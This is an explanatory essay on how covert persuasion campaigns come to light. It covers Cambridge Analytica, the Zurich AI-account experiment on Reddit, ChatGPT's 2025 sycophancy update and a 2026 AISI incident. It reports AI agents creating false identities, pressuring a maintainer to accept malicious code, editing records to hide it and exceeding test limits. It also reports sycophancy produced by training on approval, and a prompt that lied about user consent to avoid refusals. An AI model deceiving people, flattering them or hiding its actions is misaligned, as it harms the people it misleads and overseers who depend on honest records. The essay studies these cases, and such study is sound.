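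The scores may be better than those figures suggest. Suppose a model gets each trait right 40% of the time, and its errors on different traits are independent. It will be right about all five traits for about 1% of people (0.4⁵) and wrong about all five for about 8% (0.6⁵). Being right 40% of the time is worse than guessing if the only options are "high" and "low", but a little better than guessing if there are three options. Kogan told British MPs that the scores beat random guessing but were less accurate than assuming that everybody was average.

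The best-known evidence for personality targeting is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which Broadband Breakfast's *Technologist at Heart of Cambridge Analytica Privacy Scandal Defends Himself* cited against Kogan. The researchers ran three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. In one, they used likes to identify women who were probably extroverts or introverts, and showed them a beauty advertisement designed for one type or the other. Across all three, matching the advertisement to the person produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases.

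However, purchases were rare to begin with. Kogan, apparently describing the same study, said that fewer than 1 in 100 people clicked and fewer than 5 in 100 of those bought anything. That is fewer than one purchase for every 2,000 people who saw an advertisement, so even a 50% improvement adds very few. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson also objected in 2018 that the people in each group may have differed, because Facebook's software shows an advertisement to the users it expects to respond.

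Political persuasion looks even harder. Clarke cites a study of 34,000 people by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), who ran 59 randomised experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each, some people watched a real campaign advertisement and a control group watched an unrelated one. On average, the campaign advertisements moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points. The effects varied little between advertisements or between viewers. If that is right, choosing who sees which advertisement would achieve little.

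Some later work is more favourable to targeting. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues measured which messages worked on which kinds of people, then used the results to assign messages to new participants. In their first study, targeting beat other strategies by 70% or more on average, though mostly on one of the two policies tested. Targeting on more than one characteristic did not help further, so a campaign might get most of the benefit from a single fact such as a voter's party. AI chatbots can adapt to a person far more than an advertisement can, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested them in experiments with nearly 77,000 participants. Personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions.

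Hersh suggests several reasons why political targeting disappoints. Campaigns rarely learn whether they persuaded someone, because the ballot is secret. The firm defined persuadable voters as people who were likely to vote but whose choice the campaign couldn't predict, which has almost nothing to do with who is open to persuasion. Campaigns also misidentify voters. The models he studied were wrong about 25–30% of the voters they identified as black or Hispanic, and personality should be harder to predict than race. In his experiments, voters punished candidates for messages meant for somebody else, which often cancelled out the gains.

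None of this rules out a small effect. About 78,000 votes across three states decided the 2016 election, so an effect too small for most experiments to detect could have changed the result, though the same is true of almost everything else either campaign did.

### A data scandal and a sales pitch

Many people saw the affair as a grave misuse of personal data, and others saw a product that didn't do what its makers claimed, but these views are compatible. Taking people's data by deception is wrong even if the data turns out to be useless, and regulators punished the companies without deciding whether any voter had changed sides. The FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had collected the data deceptively. Facebook paid £500,000 in Britain and agreed to a $5 billion penalty in the United States for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. Nix received a seven-year ban on directing British companies.

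The customers' experience fits the second view. The Texas Tribune (2018) reported that Cruz's campaign paid the firm more than $5.8 million, and according to Voice Media Group, the campaign later felt it hadn't got its money's worth. But a losing campaign has its own reasons to blame a contractor.

Nix had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and his story changed. Briant, in *Written evidence submitted by Dr Emma Briant*, recalls that Nix first said the firm had used personality techniques for Trump, then said it had used them only for Cruz and for foreign and commercial clients.

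The former employees had less obvious reasons. Wylie called the firm's product a "psychological warfare mind-fuck tool", and Kaiser said that it had bombarded voters "until they saw the world the way we wanted them to". Both may have believed this, since their employer told clients the same thing. But a whistleblower's story also matters more if the firm's methods worked. When MPs asked Wylie for evidence that the firm's work had affected the referendum, he compared it to doping at the Olympics, where an athlete who cheats loses the medal whether or not the drug made a difference. That is a fair argument about cheating, but it isn't evidence that the firm's work had an effect.

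Kogan had the opposite incentive, because he had done less harm if the data was worthless. His claim that there was "almost no chance" it could have helped a campaign needs the same caution. Denham's findings are stronger evidence because her staff examined the servers, but she investigated how the firm handled data, not whether it changed minds.

Wylie was a good witness to the data deal because he had helped arrange it, and investigators could check his account against contracts, emails and Facebook's admission. Neither he nor Kaiser could offer comparable proof that the firm had influenced voters. They knew what the firm had told its clients, but no one has produced an internal company measurement of how many people changed their minds.

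## AI accounts on Reddit, 2024–2025: disclosed by the researchers who ran them

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million subscribers where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers used 34 accounts, many of which claimed invented identities, and did not tell anyone on the forum that the comments were AI-written. Users can award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view, and the accounts' 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025).

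Users of r/changemyview award a "delta" to comments that change their view, so anyone could see when the AI accounts had persuaded someone, whereas Cambridge Analytica's clients had little evidence of persuasion beyond the firm's own claims. But the forum learned of the experiment only because the researchers told the moderators afterwards.

### How the accounts worked

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They first filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then assigned the rest at random to one of three conditions:

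- **Generic:** the AI models saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalization:** the models also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Another model had made these from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community Aligned:** a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past, wrote the replies.

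For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies. Another model picked a winner through a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. A researcher reviewed every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

Many comments claiming invented identities passed this review. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another to be a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a third to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some personal, professional or social identity. These claims were false because an AI model has no job, ethnicity or childhood.

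The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reprinted the instructions containing this claim. The researchers probably wanted to keep the model from refusing the task, since the same sentence told it not to worry about ethics or privacy.

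### What a delta records

When someone awards a delta, a program called DeltaBot posts a notice in the same thread naming the winner, according to *I understand your perspective* (2026). But a delta doesn't always mean the person has switched sides. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals from partial changes of view and from concessions, in which someone acknowledges a good point without really changing their mind.

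The Zurich draft reproduces a thread in which someone argued for paying teachers more if their subjects were in high demand. They gave one delta to a commenter who had raised "factors that I previously ignored", and another after agreeing that all teachers should be paid well. The two deltas count equally, although the first may have been little more than thanks for a good point and the second looks like a new opinion.

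A delta also doesn't show whether the change lasted, how a comment affected the many people who read the thread without posting, or what the poster would have thought without the comment. Posters on the forum have asked to hear the other side, and several commenters are usually arguing with them, so an AI account may sometimes have earned a delta that a person would have earned later. To measure the effect, the researchers could have randomly chosen some suitable posts to leave alone, then compared how many posters in each group gave anyone a delta.

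### The comparison with human commenters

They compared their success rates with those of the forum's human commenters instead:

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
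| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | | |

(Regular users had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.)

The three AI conditions are fairly easy to compare because the researchers assigned posts to them at random. Guessing personal details added about one percentage point, a difference chance could easily produce. This fits the small gains from personalisation in the chatbot experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Imitating successful comments seems to have made the models less persuasive. None of the conditions tested the invented identities, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the lies helped.

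The comparison with people is weaker. The human baseline includes hasty replies, while each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts at replying to a post that had passed a filter. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers counted only direct replies to the original post, which the forum's rules require to challenge that post. They also reported that the AI accounts' speed didn't explain the result.

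Deleted posts are a bigger problem. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts in the period they analysed, but dropped 583 that were later deleted, which left 478. If people who hadn't been persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, dropping those posts would have inflated the success rates. The researchers don't say in the draft whether they also dropped deleted posts from the human baseline.

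The accounts earned 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7%. That is less than half the rate in the two best conditions but nearly three times the human baseline. The rate may be too low, because the comment count probably includes comments that Reddit had hidden from readers. The accounts were probably good at earning deltas, but it's hard to say how much better they were than a person who took the same care.

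The researchers wrote that the personalised accounts were approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI, which is a lot to conclude from 478 posts on one forum.

### How the forum found out

On March 17, 2025, Logan MacGregor, a volunteer moderator, opened the forum's mail at about six in the morning and found a message from the researchers. He told the podcast Community Signal that his first reaction to the other moderators was "they fucking did what?" The researchers had written voluntarily, and their study plan, which the university's ethics committee had reviewed, included telling the moderators afterwards. They also provided a list of the accounts, the draft, their ethics paperwork and the principal investigator's name.

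The moderators spent about a week agreeing on a complaint to the university, then waited for its reply. They told the forum's users on April 26, 40 days after they found out. CMV Mod Team (2025) explained the delay in *META* and listed the 13 accounts that were still active.

The researchers who ran the experiment also revealed it, as happened with Facebook's mood study, whose publication caused an outcry. AI wrote the arguments, but the researchers chose the forum, designed the conditions and approved the comments. They wanted to publish and had promised an ethics committee that they would disclose the experiment. Someone running a secret campaign for a government or a company would have had neither reason to write to the moderators.

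The deltas had been public throughout. Each one showed that one account had changed one person's view, but nothing in it connected that account to the others or to Zurich. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the publicly reported totals ran from 6 to 12 deltas per account, which wouldn't have stood out on a forum where the most successful people had 30 or more. The success rates were more unusual, but someone would have had to calculate them for every account, and a high rate could also have meant that the account belonged to a good debater.

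### Catching accounts without finding the experiment

The researchers said Reddit's automated spam filters had by then "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts. Shadowbanning hides an account's posts from other users, usually without telling its owner. But Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said the company hadn't known about the experiment until it was over.

Reddit could remove accounts without discovering the experiment, because a spam filter can remove an account without anyone asking who runs it or which other accounts belong to the same people. To discover the experiment, Reddit would have had to link the accounts, work out what they were for and trace them to a university. MacGregor says bots turn up on the forum every day and the moderators constantly shut them down, so another 21 over four months would have been easy to treat as routine.

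Before he became a moderator, MacGregor noticed one of the accounts in threads he was taking part in and correctly concluded that it was a bot. He wrongly guessed that a foreign government was behind it, although its comments made no sense as propaganda, and he didn't report it.

His story also weakens the draft's suggestion that networks of AI accounts could blend seamlessly into online communities. The researchers based this on their observation that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments. That may be literally true, since MacGregor kept his suspicion to himself, but at least one user did notice. The draft also doesn't mention the 21 accounts that the filters caught.

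### The dispute and the withdrawn draft

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that telling people in advance would have made the study impossible. They also objected to the word "bots", because a person had reviewed and posted each comment.

The moderators said they would have refused permission. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. They also said the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their original plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University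 of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Samia Hurst, a Swiss bioethicist, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people in a study must be told about its risks, even low ones.

The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator. At first it still defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal.

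That position changed because of the publicity. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and said it was preparing "formal legal demands". The university then announced that the researchers had decided not to publish and that its committee would review such studies more strictly. By April 30 the researchers' public link to the draft no longer worked, though Retraction Watch had saved a copy. The draft never went through peer review, so its success rates rest on the researchers' own unpublished analysis.

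The researchers later apologised. When MacGregor spoke to Community Signal, he still didn't know whether they would delete all the data, or whether anyone could notify every user who had interacted with the accounts.

### Detecting such accounts

Researchers have since searched the archived comments for signs that might have exposed the accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 75% of the comments appealed to outside sources and 65% to personal experience. In earlier studies of the forum, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. The AI accounts were also more likely to disagree openly, doing so in 93% of comments.

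This pattern may be less distinctive than it looks. The human figures came from other studies rather than the same threads, and an AI model did the labelling, although people checked samples of its work. Some of the disagreement may reflect the rule that direct replies must challenge the original post. Jaidka and Ahmed could look for a pattern only because the researchers had already identified the accounts.

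Software for detecting machine-written text has trouble with short comments. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ran two detectors over 223,775 comments from 149 Reddit communities. In comments, one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, could reliably recognise only GPT-4o's output. The Zurich team had used GPT-4o, but also Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) addresses a different problem, whether software can recognise persuasion in text written by people and by machines. Such software might help on a site where most posts aren't meant to persuade, but it would flag almost everyone on r/changemyview.

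The experiment's comments would have been hard to find even with a very good detector, because there were so few of them. The experiment added about 15 comments a day to a forum that, according to MacGregor, gets tens of thousands. Suppose people write 20,000 comments a day, and a detector catches every AI comment but wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. The moderators would get about 200 false alarms a day along with the 15 correct flags, and they would still have to work out that the 15 came from the same team.

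## Influence no person planned: ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 and an AI agent's false identities in 2026

The Zurich researchers could disclose the persuasion on Reddit because they had planned it. But no one at OpenAI decided in April 2025 that ChatGPT should flatter people into bad decisions, and no one at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, told an AI agent in July 2026 to invent people and use them to pressure a stranger. These are the closest real cases to a persuader without insiders, because no employee had a plan to reveal.

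The ChatGPT case fits the definition of covert persuasion only loosely. Users knew they were talking to ChatGPT, and it's hard to call its flattery an attempt to change their minds when no person intended to change them. But users didn't know that a change in training had made its praise less honest. The agent's case fits better because the agent hid who was behind its messages.

### How training on approval can produce flattery

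OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with ChatGPT in two 2025 posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-4o, one of the models the Zurich team had used. To update it, OpenAI first trained a base model on examples of ideal replies and then used reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

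That signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so the effect on training depends on how much approval counts. Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If quality makes up 80% of the total score and approval 20%, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.74. If quality makes up 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.74, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

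These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes something similar happened. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of accuracy.

### Good test results and a bad feeling

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

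Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and didn't specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and which reply people preferred. If training has taught a model to win approval through flattery, a test that measures approval will make the flattery look like an improvement.

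The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

Users had complained publicly over those few days. One pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Willison wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem. OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up but said it had also been watching "internal signals", so it's hard to say how quickly it would have acted without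 the complaints.

The size and suddenness of the change probably helped people notice it. Anyone who used ChatGPT regularly could compare its replies with those of the week before, even though OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. Users would have found the same change harder to spot if OpenAI had spread it over a year. They were also judging the text on their screens, which is easier than judging a change in their own beliefs.

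### Harm that took longer to surface

Other reports of harm took months to come out. On June 13, 2025, the *New York Times* published an article by Kashmir Hill about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. The article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April update. In August, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, wrote on social media that he had seen 12 people hospitalized that year after losing touch with reality because of AI. He later said AI was not the only factor in these cases.

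On August 26 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They had found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and alleged that it had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

Individual cases like these can't establish how often chatbots cause harm, or whether a particular person would have become ill anyway. But they show that withdrawing the April update could not have addressed every concern. Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the update, so his parents' complaint concerned a version of GPT-4o that had caused no comparable public outcry. His parents learned of the conversations because they were saved on his phone.

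### Experiments on ordinary flattery

The best-known experiments on how flattery affects people come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how common flattery was by giving 11 AI models 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. One of the models was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, from five months before the update that people complained about.

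In another experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the person's actions as justified, and it endorsed them about as often as leading commercial models did. The other had instructions to treat the same kinds of actions as unjustified.

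On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher for being in the right and about half a point lower for willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8–9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot, so the critical version may have caused some of the difference by making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants also reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised.

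*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without a chatbot, and its results are more reassuring. Each of the 1,500 participants did ten tasks from a pool of 30, which included investing money and sharing it with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI model or didn't, and then decided. The ordinary model was sycophantic by the researchers' measures, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together.

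Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. The model's replies probably contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. Flattery still mattered, because a version instructed to be more sycophantic didn't bring people as close together, though it didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot.

The two studies had seemingly opposite results on whether people like being flattered, but they made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic version of a model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, which already flattered people. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred flattery to disapproval. Both results would make sense if people like roughly the amount of flattery they already get.

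*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a similar pattern with four versions of a newer OpenAI model. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed back on answers to factual questions, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most flattering one. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy or get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They rated the most flattering version about the same as the ordinary one, but these tasks gave them little chance to see it abandon a correct answer.

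### Whether people notice

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell when a chatbot is being sycophantic. Twenty-four students who were new to machine learning each tried to fix two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. When a student had a misconception, one chatbot agreed with it and the other corrected it, but the two were otherwise designed to behave alike. Students did worse with the agreeable chatbot and kept more of their misconceptions, yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. In interviews, 71% said they had noticed no difference.

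With only 24 people, that percentage is very uncertain. But in a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues reported something similar in a much larger group. People often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had used the critical one.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that a sycophantic model does harm by selecting examples that fit what the user already believes. This may be one reason why this kind of influence is hard to see, since each example can be true and checking them one at a time won't reveal the problem. Participants in the study had to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that the numbers were even. Those who saw random examples that fitted the rule found it nearly five times as often as those who worked with an ordinary GPT model. The participants who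 used the ordinary model also became slightly more confident over the task (*d* = 0.24).

Some people do notice the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concerns in about 9% of them. Some users lost faith in their own work when they realised that their confidence had rested on flattery. Others liked being validated and found it therapeutic. A study of people discussing sycophancy can't show how many others never noticed it.

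### The maintainer who refused

In the second case, the AI agent tried to deceive a particular person, although nobody had told it to. The fullest account is AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI was testing how well AI models could solve a simulated hacking challenge. To find the limit of their abilities, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project that the public uses. The agent researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, then created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its change. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look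 harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

The behaviour began on July 25, 2026, and AISI learned of it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the proposed code change and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. They then used software and expert readers to review the records of all 122 runs, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

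AISI published its findings on August 4, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases.

Human decisions partly explain the agent's behaviour. Nobody had told it not to deceive people, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led it to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. In other runs, agents went beyond the permitted limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought the scenario was fictional.

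Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that calling this an AI "going rogue" obscures the human choices that made it possible. Her point about responsibility is fair, but the case is still useful for studying exposure because the people who made those choices didn't know about the false identities until they read the records.

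### How much these cases count against the claim

Both cases contradict the strict claim that covert influence comes to light only through insiders and records. ChatGPT's users complained within days, without a leak or a lawsuit. The maintainer turned the agent down without seeing any of AISI's records.

But the maintainer had only caught bad code. It took AISI's records to establish that an AI agent in a government test had created the people vouching for it. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to notify the users the agent had contacted. Logan MacGregor had similarly spotted a bot on Reddit but guessed wrongly who was behind it.

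The maintainer also had advantages that most targets of persuasion lack. Maintainers review proposed changes as part of their job, and a friendly sender doesn't make malicious code safe. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to cut off a friend has no code to inspect, and may be asking because they want an outside opinion.

AISI's alarm went off because of how the agent was connecting to the internet, so it didn't respond to the deception either. An agent that sent the same messages through an ordinary connection might not have triggered it, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. The records were very useful once someone had a reason to read them, which suggests that logs could provide some of the evidence that internal documents provided in earlier cases.

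Both influences were also crude. ChatGPT's praise had become so absurd that people complained publicly, and the agent was asking a stranger to accept malicious code. People caught these attempts, but that is poor evidence that they would catch a subtle one, and the experiments on ordinary flattery suggest that many wouldn't. AISI is now reviewing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

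## What gave the campaigns away, and why it was not the change in people's minds

Nobody in the cases so far discovered a campaign by noticing that people's beliefs or feelings had changed. The delay in this table runs from the start of the campaign until outsiders learned of its hidden part.

| Case | What people didn't know | What first exposed it | Delay | Evidence of an effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
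| Tobacco industry, from 1954 | That lawyers picked some of the research, staff ghost-wrote texts, and company scientists believed smoking was harmful | A paralegal's copies, then files that courts made the companies hand over | About 40 years | No measurement at the time |
| James Vicary, 1957 | That he had no real data behind his sales figures | Failed demonstrations, then his own admission | 5 months (about 5 years to the admission) | Tests found none |
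| Facebook, January 2012 | That the experiment existed | The researchers' own paper | 29 months | *d* = 0.02 for the words people wrote; no measurement of mood |
| Cambridge Analytica, from June 2014 | Where the data came from and who had a personality score | A newspaper report, which a former employee later backed with documents | 18 months (45 to the former employee's account) | No measurement |
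| Reddit, from November 2024 | That AI wrote the comments and the identities were false | The researchers' message to the moderators | 4 months | 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, with no posts left alone for comparison |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | That a change in training had made its praise less honest | Users' complaints about its replies | Days | No measurement for this update |
| AI agent, July 2026 | That one agent was behind several identities | A security alarm, then the agent's logs | 3 days | The maintainer refused |

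Insiders and compelled records were decisive in exposing the tobacco companies and Cambridge Analytica. Outsiders had voiced suspicions or even published a story years earlier, but the companies could deny them until somebody produced documents. Vicary and the researchers behind the Facebook and Reddit experiments gave themselves away. Vicary claimed an effect in public, so others could test it. The researchers wanted to publish, and the Zurich team had registered its study plan in advance, as Jaidka and Ahmed note.

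If changes in people's minds gave campaigns away, you would expect the most effective campaigns to be exposed soonest. Seven cases are too few to test this, and most of them have no measured effect. But the delays have simpler explanations. The 29 months before Facebook's experiment came to light included the time the researchers took to write up and publish their results, and the Zurich team's experiment stayed hidden for four months, until the team had finished collecting data.

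The cartoon camel campaign comes closest to an exception, because researchers measured a change in which cigarettes children smoked. They knew what to measure because the advertisements were public.

### How many people it takes to see a small shift

Say a hidden campaign raises support for a policy from 50% to 51%. When opinion is evenly split, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is 0.5, so the effect size is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. That is the same size as the main results of Facebook's experiment.

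To detect an effect of size *d* by comparing two groups, you need roughly this many people in each:

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, which is called its power. With *d* = 0.02, the formula gives 15.7 / 0.0004, or about 39,000 people in each group. Kramer and colleagues had about 155,000 in each group, which is why they could detect the effect.

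An ordinary opinion poll can't reliably detect such a campaign's effect on people's opinions. If a pollster asked 1,000 people before the campaign and another 1,000 afterwards, the two polls would show a statistically significant change about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if opinion hadn't changed at all.

The people affected have even less evidence. Participants in Facebook's experiment wrote about 200 words each that week, and the filter lowered the share of positive words by a tenth of a percentage point. That works out to one fewer positive word every five weeks. No one could notice this in their own writing, or in a friend's.

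A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a campaign reaches one person in ten and raises support among them by ten points, from 50% to 60%. Someone who knows whom it reached needs only about 390 people in each group to detect the change. An outsider who doesn't know can only look at the whole population, where support has risen by one point, and so needs about 39,000 in each group, a hundred times as many.

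### A shift has many possible causes

Even with enough polling to establish that support had risen by one point, the outsider wouldn't know why. Opinions also move with the news, prices, and other public debates, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate those effects from a campaign's. Belief that smoking causes lung cancer rose while the tobacco industry was trying to prevent it, so someone who inferred a campaign from the trend would have concluded that the persuaders were trying to spread that belief.

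Advertisers face this problem even though they know what they showed, to whom and when. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) compares the effect of price on shoppers to a hammer and that of advertising to "a feather in a strong wind". Purchases vary so much for other reasons that researchers have run field experiments on 500,000 people or more to measure the effect of display advertisements.

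*Close Enough?* (2022) examined whether advertisers could skip experiments and rely on the data that large advertising platforms usually record. It concluded that those data were inadequate for reliable estimates. It also describes a 2011 study of an advertisement shown to 95% of a site's American traffic. That left so few unexposed Americans that the researchers had to use people in other countries for a non-experimental comparison.

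A persuader also has a reason not to measure its own effect. A control group doesn't get the message, so a company that already believes its advertising works expects to lose sales by keeping one. This may be part of why nobody has produced an internal measurement of how many votes Cambridge Analytica changed. If the firm never kept a control group, a defector had no such number to leak.

### What only the experimenter can see

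Random assignment solves most of these problems. If a coin toss decides who gets a message, the news, prices and everything else should affect both groups about equally, and a difference too big to be chance must come from the message. But you can make the comparison only if you know who was in which group. Someone reading the updates in Facebook's experiment without that list would have seen only millions of ordinary posts.

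This is true even of very large effects. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Of the participants who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. Others talked to an AI model instructed to steer them towards the sponsored books, and 61.2% of them chose one.

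By the formula above, about two dozen people in each group would usually be enough to reveal a difference that big. Yet when the researchers asked the people who had talked to the persuasive model, only 22.3% said they had noticed any bias.

The researchers could see the effect because they had the list of sponsored books. They had picked those books at random, so a sponsored book was on average no better or worse than any other, and a shopper who chose one could give a good reason for wanting it. An outsider with full purchase records but no list would have seen only people buying a variety of books.

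People also mostly stood by their choices. When the researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, those who had talked to a persuasive model kept their books about as often as those who had used search. The researchers then explained the experiment and said which books were sponsored. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive model, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, from roughly a third, so most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it.

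### The Russian accounts on Twitter

The study of Russia's 2016 campaign shows how hard it is to find an effect even when you know what to look for. Twitter identified the Internet Research Agency's accounts, by a process it has never described publicly, and released data on them. Eady and colleagues could then pick out the agency's posts from those they had collected during the election.

The polling firm YouGov surveyed the study's 1,496 participants between April and the end of October 2016, then asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers also collected all 1.2 billion posts published in the eight months before the election by the accounts that participants followed.

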